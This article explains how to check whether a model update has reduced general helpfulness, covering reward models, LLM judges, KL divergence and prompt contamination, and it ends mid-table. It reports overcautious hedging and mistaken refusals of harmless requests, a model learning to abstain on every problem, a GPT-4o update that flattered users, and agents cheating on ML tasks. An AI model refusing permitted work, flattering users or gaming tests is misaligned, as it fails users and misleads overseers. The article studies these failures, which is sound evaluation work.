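# Measuring general helpfulness after model updates with held-out prompts and reward-model judgements

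## How a before-and-after helpfulness check works

A before-and-after helpfulness check tests whether further training has made a language model worse at ordinary requests. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers often keep training a model that already works, for example to teach it a company's products or to make it refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and any such change is called a model update. The check compares the updated model with the baseline, which is the same model before the update. Both answer the same general prompts, none of which appeared in the training, and a grader scores the answers. The grader is either a reward model, which outputs a number, or a large language model (LLM) instructed to act as judge.

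### Why narrow training needs a general check

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training it for one behaviour can disturb others. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) report an extreme case in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on questions and answers drawn from recent biomedical articles. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, fell from 71% to 9%. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the model had learned to answer briefly. When a prompt requested a letter to a friend about going to vote, all in lowercase, the baseline wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned model wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

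Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed within three points of the baseline across three models and two subject areas, while scores on benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to each option, so the model never had to write anything, and this kind of damage shows up only when someone grades full answers.

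*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it on people's rankings of its answers. People strongly preferred the new answers, but scores dropped on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to leave models unaligned. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last training stage reversed much of the drop.

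Later work writes the tax as a subtraction. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) it is

Δ_tax = Φ(baseline) − Φ(updated model),

where Φ is the score on some general set of tests, so a positive tax means harm. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same difference, averaged over benchmarks that lie outside the alignment data. Its size depends on when one looks and at what. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed a 3-billion-parameter model through training on human preferences. As its reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, but common-sense question answering improved before it declined.

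Some researchers now use such a comparison to screen training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that fix faults such as deception in small models. Their evaluator rejected any method whose trained model scored clearly below the baseline on MMLU, IFEval or GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. None of these benchmarks measures how helpful open-ended answers are, so a model could pass and still have become tiresome to talk to.

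### An assistant that learns to admit uncertainty

One of the faults Chen and colleagues studied was answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance. In a hypothetical example, a developer has an assistant with this fault. The developer fine-tunes it on questions it cannot answer reliably, using target answers in which it admits this, and then wants to know whether it still handles everyday requests as well as before. The developer checks this with 500 everyday prompts on topics such as cooking, emails and spreadsheet formulas.

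In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to add words like "possibly" or "likely" depending on how consistently they gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Training models to express uncertainty can also go badly wrong. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model full reward for solving a maths problem correctly, none for a wrong solution and partial reward for "I don't know". Under a standard reinforcement learning method, the model could end up abstaining on every problem. Once it almost always abstains, it rarely produces the correct solutions whose higher reward would teach it to try again.

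An update is more likely to make an assistant slightly less helpful than to cause a total collapse, and a slight loss is harder to notice without a careful check. Ouyang and colleagues found, for example, that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. They suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. The labellers may have favoured hedged answers as a result, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. In the running example, a grader that favours hedging could score the over-cautious assistant higher than its baseline.

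### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. They trained it on comparisons by human labellers, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields a set of pairs with a preferred and a rejected response.

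The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable, which means minimising the loss

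L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and E the average over all pairs. If the model scores the preferred response two points higher, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores that response two points lower, the pair adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the training.

The loss formula uses only differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt (a prompt offset) leaves the loss unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. The scale also has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose one by shifting their scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a small model averaged −2.89 on helpfulness prompts before training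 and −1.15 after two training stages. The meaningful result is the rise of 1.74, and the negative second average does not mean that the answers were unhelpful.

### LLM judges

An LLM can judge answers without preference training for the task. The evaluator gives it instructions, the prompt and what it needs to judge, and it returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described two common forms in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A pointwise judge grades a single answer, while a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used Command A as a pointwise judge to rate another model's answers to a public set of instructions from 1 to 10 for helpfulness after each round of deleting some of that model's weights.

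A before-and-after check compares only two models, so it largely avoids the scaling problem Zheng and colleagues noted in pairwise judging, where the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, is a bigger problem. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time, and the other judges they tried were less consistent. They addressed this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times.

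The choice between scoring answers separately and comparing them directly matters a good deal for small changes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Scoring from 0 to 100 produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, largely because the judge used only about twenty distinct values, while direct comparison produced ties on 3.9%. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so it was mostly finding real differences.

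Pairwise comparison can also pick up irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to answers and found that these flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. An update that changes the tone of nearly every answer, as uncertainty training may, is exposed to both problems. For such updates, using both pairwise comparisons and absolute scores seems worth the extra computation.

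### How far the update moved the model

Scores rank answers. They do not measure how much the model changed, and for that researchers usually turn to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the updated model and π₀ for the baseline, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)],

averaged over prompts x and over answers y that the updated model writes. To estimate it, one samples answers from the updated model, computes how probable each answer is under both models and averages the difference of the logarithms. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the updated model writes things the baseline would rarely have written. Training on human feedback commonly subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, partly to limit overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

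A large KL divergence between the old and new models is a good reason to run the check, but somebody still has to look at the answers, because an update can move a model a long way in a useful direction. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) comes closest to suggesting that KL divergence could replace the check. It measured divergence on the new task alone, with the two models' roles in the formula reversed, and used it to predict how much a model forgot elsewhere. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification setting and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation across its own models and methods, with a correlation of 0.52, which as a straight-line fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation.

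### One prompt through the procedure

The developer in the example first chooses the 500 prompts, before either model answers any, and removes every prompt that also occurs in the fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues were stricter and tested only on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. One of the 500 prompts is a question about how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

Next, both models answer under the same settings, including the system instructions, chat formatting, length limit and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A difference in any of these could create a gap in scores unrelated to the update. The baseline answers that the egg needs ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cold water so that it peels easily. The updated model replies that it is hard to say exactly, that egg size and stove both matter, and that about ten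 to twelve minutes often works, though it cannot be certain.

The reward model then scores the baseline's answer 1.8 and the updated model's hedged answer 0.9. These scores imply a 29% chance, σ(−0.9) under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a person would prefer the hedged answer. A pointwise judge gives both answers 8 out of 10 because both contain the right number of minutes. A pairwise judge picks the baseline's answer in both presentation orders. If its choice had changed with the order, the prompt would have counted as a tie.

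To aggregate, the developer can average the change in score over all prompts, or compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which the updated model's answer comes out ahead, with ties counted as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts.

Eisenstein and colleagues reported both an average reward and a win rate from their reward model, and added a second win rate from an LLM judge. In the invented example the results look like this:

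| Grader | Verdict on the egg prompt | Wins / ties / losses over 500 prompts | Win rate | Average score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | loss | 230 / 0 / 270 | 46% | 1.20 → 1.10 |
| Pointwise LLM judge | tie | 95 / 300 / 105 | 49% | 7.90 → 7.88 |
| Pairwise LLM judge, both orders | loss | 190 / 90 / 220 | 47% | none |

The last step is to compare the win rate with 50%, which would mean no overall change. The three graders' win rates are all slightly below that. Whether this result should stop a release depends on a rule, preferably one the developer chose beforehand. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its score lay below the baseline's.

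### Which prompts, which score, which grader

The figures in the table would change with different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are common in public benchmarks, made up about 18% of their customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The uncertain assistant might look careful when answering 500 trivia questions but never hedge when writing 500 birthday messages.

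They would change with the score too, as the egg prompt did when it went from a tie to a loss. A score can also miss the problem an update causes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before a release included one for "general usefulness", and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o generally looked good on the tests it ran. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch date because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, which no test in the release process had tracked.

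The results would also change with the grader. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned several models to work alongside a safety filter and compared each with its baseline, prompt by prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model was still rated more helpful than its baseline, but the smaller ones were now rated less helpful than theirs.

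## Helpfulness told apart from capability, instruction following and safety

General helpfulness is the quality of a model's answers to ordinary, open-ended requests. A request is ordinary if people commonly send it to an assistant, and open-ended if many different answers would do, so that no answer key exists. Planning a week of dinners is one example, and softening an email to a landlord is another. In symbols, the helpfulness of a model π is

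H(π) = E[q(x, y)],

averaged over ordinary requests x and over the answers y that the model writes to them, where q(x, y) is how well the answer serves the person who asked. A before-and-after check estimates H(π) − H(π₀), with π₀ as the baseline and a grader standing in for q.

Other common measures replace some part of this formula. A knowledge or reasoning test replaces q with agreement with an answer key, and IFEval replaces it with a program that checks stated constraints. Perplexity is computed from the probability the model assigns to text that someone else wrote, so it doesn't use the model's own answers. A safety test uses dangerous requests instead of ordinary ones and gives high scores to different answers.

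### Higher test scores, worse answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, researchers at Princeton trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one task at a time. The tasks were following IFEval-style constraints, answering MMLU questions and solving Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one.

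An appendix gives the trained models' results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions on which an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference model's, in this case GPT-4's. Because the win rates below are measured against GPT-4, an update that changed nothing would leave the win rate at its initial value rather than 50%. The last two columns show the average change, in percentage points, on the benchmarks the model was not trained on.

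| Model and initial win rate | Trained on | Win rate after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate after reinforcement learning | Other benchmarks, supervised | Other benchmarks, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 41.6% | IFEval | 23.5% | 43.1% | −27.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama, 41.6% | MMLU | 11.6% | 41.2% | −38.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama, 41.6% | Countdown | 0.0% | 42.0% | −36.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, 36.5% | IFEval | 22.5% | 35.2% | −5.6 | −0.2 |
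| Qwen, 36.5% | MMLU | 19.9% | 36.0% | −14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, 36.5% | Countdown | 0.4% | 34.6% | −29.2 | +0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on MMLU raised Llama's MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points, but its win rate fell by 30 points. Fine-tuning on IFEval raised its IFEval accuracy by 25.2 points and lowered its win rate by 18.1 points. A developer who measured only the trained skill would have judged both updates successful.

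Learning the task did not have to cause the loss. Reinforcement learning improved Llama by 14.6 points on MMLU and by 60.4 on Countdown, and its win rate after each run was within half a point of its starting value. Qwen's win rate fell after every reinforcement learning run, but by at most 1.9 points. The appendix gives no margins of error, so changes this small, including Llama's rise to 43.1%, may be noise.

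### Lost ability or a changed answer format

A lower win rate can mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but answers in an unsuitable form. *Retaining by Doing* does not separate the two. The 0.0% win rate against GPT-4 after Countdown training hints that the model was treating every request as a number puzzle, since a model that was only weaker would presumably still win occasionally. Copying another model's style cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a smaller Llama trained on its own correct MMLU answers lost 34.6 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the larger model.

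After the biomedical and engineering fine-tuning by Shi and colleagues, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 36 points on average. The share of answers from which the scoring program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%. Formatting problems clearly account for much of the drop in accuracy, but not every unreadable answer contributed to it, because some would have been wrong in any format.

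The one-sentence letter about voting was typical of these models. The median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and the median solution to a maths problem from 242 to 42. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those that shortened their answers most tended to lose the most accuracy. In maths, the form of an answer is hard to separate from the model's ability, because a model that skips the written working also loses the steps it would have used to reach the result. But accuracy canfall even when length doesn't, as one training variant lost 4.3 points while its maths solutions stayed as long as before.

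*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case, in which models trained further on code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then append some code. Including a few worked examples in the prompt eased the problem. A developer can test for this by adding example answers to the prompt and grading again. Any points regained were probably lost because of the form of the answers.

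The whole fall counts as a loss of general helpfulness, whatever its cause, because someone who asked for a letter and got an equation has not been helped. The cause does matter when choosing how to repair the model. Shi and colleagues had the baseline model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning, then trained the model to stay close to the baseline on those answers while it learned the new facts. This cut the average decline on five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the model learned the facts about as well as before.

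### Obeying instructions

Giving 300 words to a user who asked for 100 is unhelpful, so following instructions is part of being helpful. But an update can improve other parts of helpfulness while making instruction following worse. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an example. The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, sampled two answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had a grader pick the better one. They kept the 40% of pairs that the grader judged to differ most and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

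They repeated this with several graders. One was Skywork, a reward model that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and another was an LLM judge that gave each answer an overall score. In their own method, the same judge, helped by small programs, scored each answer against a checklist written for that instruction. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model to imitate a larger one.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | FollowBench | IFEval, strict |
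|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Trained on Skywork's choices | 44.8 | 55.1 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Trained on the LLM judge's choices | 28.8 | 51.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| Trained on checklist scores | 36.2 | 54.6 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| Imitating a larger model | 36.1 | 32.6 | 69.9 | 64.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use general requests. FollowBench uses requests with explicit constraints, and its column shows how often an answer met all the constraints in a request. Training on Skywork's choices raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points, or 5.3 after correcting for answer length, but lowered both constraint scores.

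The Skywork model's drop of 1.9 points on FollowBench is small. Some of its loss under IFEval's strict scoring may be trivial, because its score rose from 75.0 to 75.8 under the looser scoring, which tidies an answer slightly before checking it. The model also improved on InFoBench, a third test of constraints. Its clearest decline was on FollowBench's content constraints, which specify what an answer must cover. It satisfied 52.8% of these requests, down from 60.0%, while it improved slightly on format and style.

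One possible reason is that a model trained on scores like Skywork's learns preferences that have little to do with the instruction. For a prompt that asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", Skywork gave one grammatical sentence about a forest 33.1 and another 8.0, although both met the request.

In the last row of the table, imitating a larger model raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 18.7, although both benchmarks are meant to represent everyday requests. With the length correction, the AlpacaEval score also fell, from 36.2 to 33.3, but by far less than the Arena-Hard score. A claim that an update preserved general helpfulness therefore needs to specify which prompts and scoring method were used.

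### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

and lower is better. Each prediction starts from the true preceding text, so the model never has to live with its own earlier choices. A choice that shapes the whole answer can almost vanish in the average.

Suppose the fixed text is a good 200-token answer, and an update raises the model's chance of stopping after the first sentence from almost zero to 50%. This halves the probability of the next token in the text, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss and 0.0035 to the average loss per token. Perplexity therefore rises by only about 0.35%, even though half of the updated model's answers to this request would end after one sentence.

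This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, in which the fine-tuned models' written answers collapsed while their MMLU scores barely changed. Like perplexity, those scores depend on the probability the model assigns to given text. Perplexity can also get worse for harmless reasons. If an update replaces long essays with short, direct answers, the old essays become less probable even if users prefer the new style.

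### Benchmarks alone, or rated answers as well

Many studies of side effects use only benchmarks. In one of the most careful, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on multiple-choice questions from 12 public benchmarks. Because remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another, they counted the questions that went from right to wrong (negative flips) separately from those that went from wrong to right.

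They also corrected for guessing. If a model that does not know the answer picks at random among k options, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck alone is

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy. Say accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 15% of the questions went from right to wrong. Luck accounts for 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 13% as forgetting. Even this remainder may include knowledge that the model still has but no longer produces when asked, as Harmon and colleagues point out.

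Using this method, they found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to plain requests, caused low to moderate forgetting. Losses were larger on questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths showed sizeable gains. The method needs no grader, so its results are free of grader bias. But it only works for questions with an answer key and a fixed number of options, which excludes requests such as writing a birthday message.

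*Retaining by Doing* reports both benchmark scores and AlpacaEval win rates for the same updates, which is rare. Both measures show that supervised fine-tuning did far more damage than reinforcement learning, but they differ on how much. After supervised fine-tuning on IFEval, Qwen's average on the other benchmarks fell by 5.6 points, which a developer might accept, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by more than a third, from 36.5% to 22.5%. The benchmark average is hard to interpret because it combines maths and knowledge with two safety datasets.

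*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used a long list of benchmarks as well as rated answers to 1,000 general instructions. After the researchers deleted weights that supported harmful answers, most scores fell little or not at all. The largest drop was in a group that combined IFEval with the rated answers. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had become more cautious and refused harmless requests, including some for financial advice. A multiple-choice test of school subjects would probably not have revealed these refusals.

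### Safety and the refusal case

Safety is the degree to which a model avoids causing harm, and it can rise while helpfulness falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare updated models with their baselines separately on helpfulness and safety. The models answered questions about images, and many of the questions invited harmful answers.

One update to the model LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety win rate of 68.7% on one test set but a helpfulness win rate of only 17.4%. Another update had the opposite effect on a second set, with 43.5% for safety and 73.8% for helpfulness. The researchers' own method, which trained separate models of the two qualities, improved both on each set. Because so many of the prompts were dangerous, "helpful" in these results does not mean general helpfulness as defined above.

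Refusals are where the two qualities collide most directly. As Ji and colleagues note, declining to answer may keep a model safe but make it much less helpful. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse dangerous requests and checks it with 500 prompts, 25 of which happen to be dangerous. An LLM judge, told to rate helpfulness from 0 to 10 and to ignore safety, gives every refusal a zero. The invented results might look like this:

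| Prompts | Baseline's average | Updated model's average | Effect on the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dangerous, now refused | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.40 |
| 10 harmless, refused by mistake | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.16 |
| 465 harmless, answered | 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.19 |
| All 500 | 8.0 | 7.63 | −0.37 |

The largest part of the apparent loss of helpfulness comes from the model refusing dangerous prompts, as the update was meant to teach it to do. Without the 25 dangerous prompts, the average rises slightly, from 8.00 to 8.03, but small improvements elsewhere hide the ten mistaken refusals. The developer should therefore leave dangerous prompts out of the helpfulness average, test them separately for safety and count the refusals among the harmless prompts.

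Safety researchers already use a similar scale, except that a lower score means a better model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a complete refusal and 1 to a fully compliant harmful answer.

A developer could instead instruct the judge to give full marks for an appropriate refusal. The helpfulness score would then depend partly on which requests the judge classifies as warranting refusal, including borderline cases such as questions about risky investments. Giving every refusal a zero also ignores the differences between refusals. Ji and colleagues labelled their training data on a safety scale from −3 to 3, on which a bare refusal earns 0 or 1, while a response that also warns and advises the user can earn 2 or 3.

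## What the prompts must be held out from

In a before-and-after check, the developer has to keep the prompts separate from the examples the update trained on, the type of task those examples teach, the data that trained the grader, and decisions such as which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to release. A prompt set can meet some of these requirements and fail others, and the resulting errors depend on which ones it fails.

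### The update's training examples

If a test prompt also occurs in the fine-tuning data, the updated model has practised its answer and the baseline has not. Suppose 50 of the 500 everyday prompts leaked into the uncertain assistant's training data, together with good answers. If the updated model wins 80% of those prompts and 46% of the rest, its overall win rate is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 46% = 49.4%,

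and a real deficit of four points almost disappears. The error can also run the other way. If the leaked examples taught the model to admit ignorance, it will do so again in the test, and the developer will mistake a trained response for a side effect.

Developers usually look for leaks by searching for shared runs of words, known as n-grams. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the team behind the open model family Tülu 3 used 8-grams and found prompts from popular evaluations in popular open training datasets. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scan of all the training data for another open model family against 208 benchmarks. The worst-affected dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents. In a dataset of a million documents, that rate would produce 260 matches, enough to expose half of a 500-prompt test.

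N-gram searches also miss near-duplicates, so the *K2-Horizon* scan does not find paraphrased or translated items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4's score on the test. It also reports overlap with tests in text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a developer who trains on synthetic data can leak a test into the training data without copying anything from it.

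*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search. A program computes the share of each benchmark question's 8- and 13-word runs that also occur in a training prompt. It then cuts both texts into overlapping 512-byte windows, and an embedding model turns each window into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An LLM judge then reviews the closest candidates if their word overlap is at least 0.5 or their vector similarity is at least 0.75. The developers delete the training examples that the judge rates as seriously contaminating.

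Holding out prompts requires deciding when two prompts count as the same. One workable test is whether a memorised answer to one would also answer the other. By this test, "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and "How many minutes does a hard-boiled egg need?" are the same prompt, so if one was in training, the other can't be used in the check. A question about boiling pasta would be a new prompt.

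The baseline's earlier training may also have included public prompts. If the update degrades some memorised answers, the score falls even though the model handles unfamiliar requests as well as before.

### The trained task type

A prompt can be new and still belong to a type of task the update taught. Whether that is a problem depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes training for writing and instruction following. The researchers compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and deleted a prompt only if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if it shared both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named entity, with one. The filter removed 27 prompts. They deliberately kept prompts that shared only a task type or template with a test prompt, which was reasonable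 because a test of whether training improved a model's writing has to contain writing tasks.

A developer looking for side effects needs prompts of types the model wasn't trained on in the update. In *Retaining by Doing*, for example, fine-tuning on MMLU damaged the model's general answers, and testing on more multiple-choice questions would have hidden this. Even a modest share of prompts of the trained type can hide such damage. If they make up 30% of the set, and the win rate rises by 10 points on them but falls by 4 points on the rest, the overall win rate still rises by 0.2 points.

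Deleting all such prompts is not ideal either, since ordinary users send them too. It seems better to label them and report their results separately. For the uncertain assistant, obscure factual questions are clearly the trained type and birthday messages clearly are not. The egg question is factual, but the baseline answers it reliably, so it would reveal misplaced caution.

### The grader's training data

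A reward model trained on a prompt has learned to score one particular answer to it above another. It may then give higher scores to new answers to that prompt that resemble the higher-scored one. This biases the comparison if one model's answers resemble that answer more than the other model's do, for instance because the update used answers from the same source.

Overlap also makes it harder to measure how good a grader is. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, contains 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and counts how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) searched public preference datasets for these prompts and found matches for 800 of them in Preference 700K, 381 in Nectar and 673 in the first version of their own dataset. Most of the affected pairs in their own dataset came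 from a set of prompts that a large Llama model had generated. The RewardBench team suspected that this model had been trained on the test prompts.

When Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained their two reward models, the average scores unexpectedly rose, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. They suggested that the preferences in many of the removed pairs had conflicted with those in RewardBench. A shared prompt is therefore a reason to suspect that a score is inflated, but not proof.

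People outside the developer often can't check for overlap. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta disclosed little more about Llama 2's preference data than that it included over a million comparisons, and that for Llama 3 it gave only a combined figure of 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling. Better documentation helps, but there can still be a lot of data to search. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) were trained on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources.

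For an LLM judge, the relevant data include its pretraining text, which may contain any public prompt set and published answers to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an indirect test for models with undisclosed training data, in which researchers slightly alter a benchmark's questions to see which models had learned the originals. A developer could similarly reword some prompts without changing their meaning and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

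The surest solution is to use unpublished prompts. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from human-written requests in unreleased conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Most earlier tests reused prompts from benchmarks that also measure the finished language models. A reward model's score could then appear to predict its usefulness in practice simply because both were measured on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty of those benchmarks and found no overlap.

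Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Unfamiliar prompts are only one possible reason. The new test usually asks for the best of four answers instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It also adds difficult material, such as precise instructions.

### Decisions made with the scores

A developer who uses the test prompts to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick one that was lucky on those prompts. Suppose 18 checkpoints are equally good, and each one's measured win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If these errors are independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint's win rate will be about 4 points too high on average, enough to make a true 46% look like 50%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the actual bias would be smaller.

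The remedy is to make choices using one set of prompts and report results on another. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) did this in *What should post-training optimize?*, which compared ways of training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. After removing duplicates and prompts that overlapped with the dataset's own test split, they set aside 34,994 prompts for training, 512 for validation and 2,000 for final evaluation, with no prompt in more than one group.

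The researchers used the validation prompts only to select checkpoints. Every 25 steps, up to step 450, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 128 validation prompts. A reward model scored them, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest average score over the ten best answers per prompt. The main results come from 250 of the held-out prompts. A confirmation run used 500, but these include the original 250, so only half of the prompts provide new evidence.

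Clean validation prompts do not guarantee a good choice of checkpoint. On the 500 prompts, the researchers' method beat GRPO, a standard method, by 1.34 reward points when each model wrote 128 answers and only the best counted. With both methods stopped at step 450, the lead was 0.99. The lead shrank mostly because GRPO scored higher on the held-out prompts at step 450 than at step 100, which the selection rule had picked.

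The UltraFeedback design uses separate prompts for training, choosing a checkpoint and evaluation. All three sets come from the same source, so the design does not hold out any task types. It can therefore test whether training worked, but not whether the model got worse at other kinds of request.

The design also does not establish that the grader had never seen the prompts. The grader was one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose public data sources may include UltraFeedback. It was also the reward model used in training, which raises separate problems. Near-duplicate prompts may also remain across the groups. For a second dataset, Li and colleagues report that the groups' prompt hashes do not overlap, but a hash is a short code computed from the exact text, so changing even a comma produces a different one.

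A public prompt set can gradually become less useful as a test, even if no model ever trains on it. Each team keeps the changes that raised its score and publishes them for the next team to build on. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, lists repeated querying of one test set among the known forms of leakage.

RewardBench scores show signs of this. Wang and colleagues combined their reward model's five ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, using weights they had tuned on RewardBench. Their best model scored 92.0%, 1.2 points above the next model in their comparison. It would have scored 1.0 point lower using the helpfulness rating alone. Some of that difference may reflect a real benefit from the other ratings, but the tuning makes it impossible to tell how much.

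Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that as open reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, their results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. A developer can still use an old public set to compare results with earlier work, but should base the release decision on a private set that nobody consults during development.

### Whose requests the common sets contain

Even perfectly separated prompts tell a developer only about the kinds of request they contain. The best-known public sets differ considerably:

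| Prompt set | Size | Where the prompts came from | Language and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 prompts | Several earlier test sets | English; mostly questions and short writing tasks |
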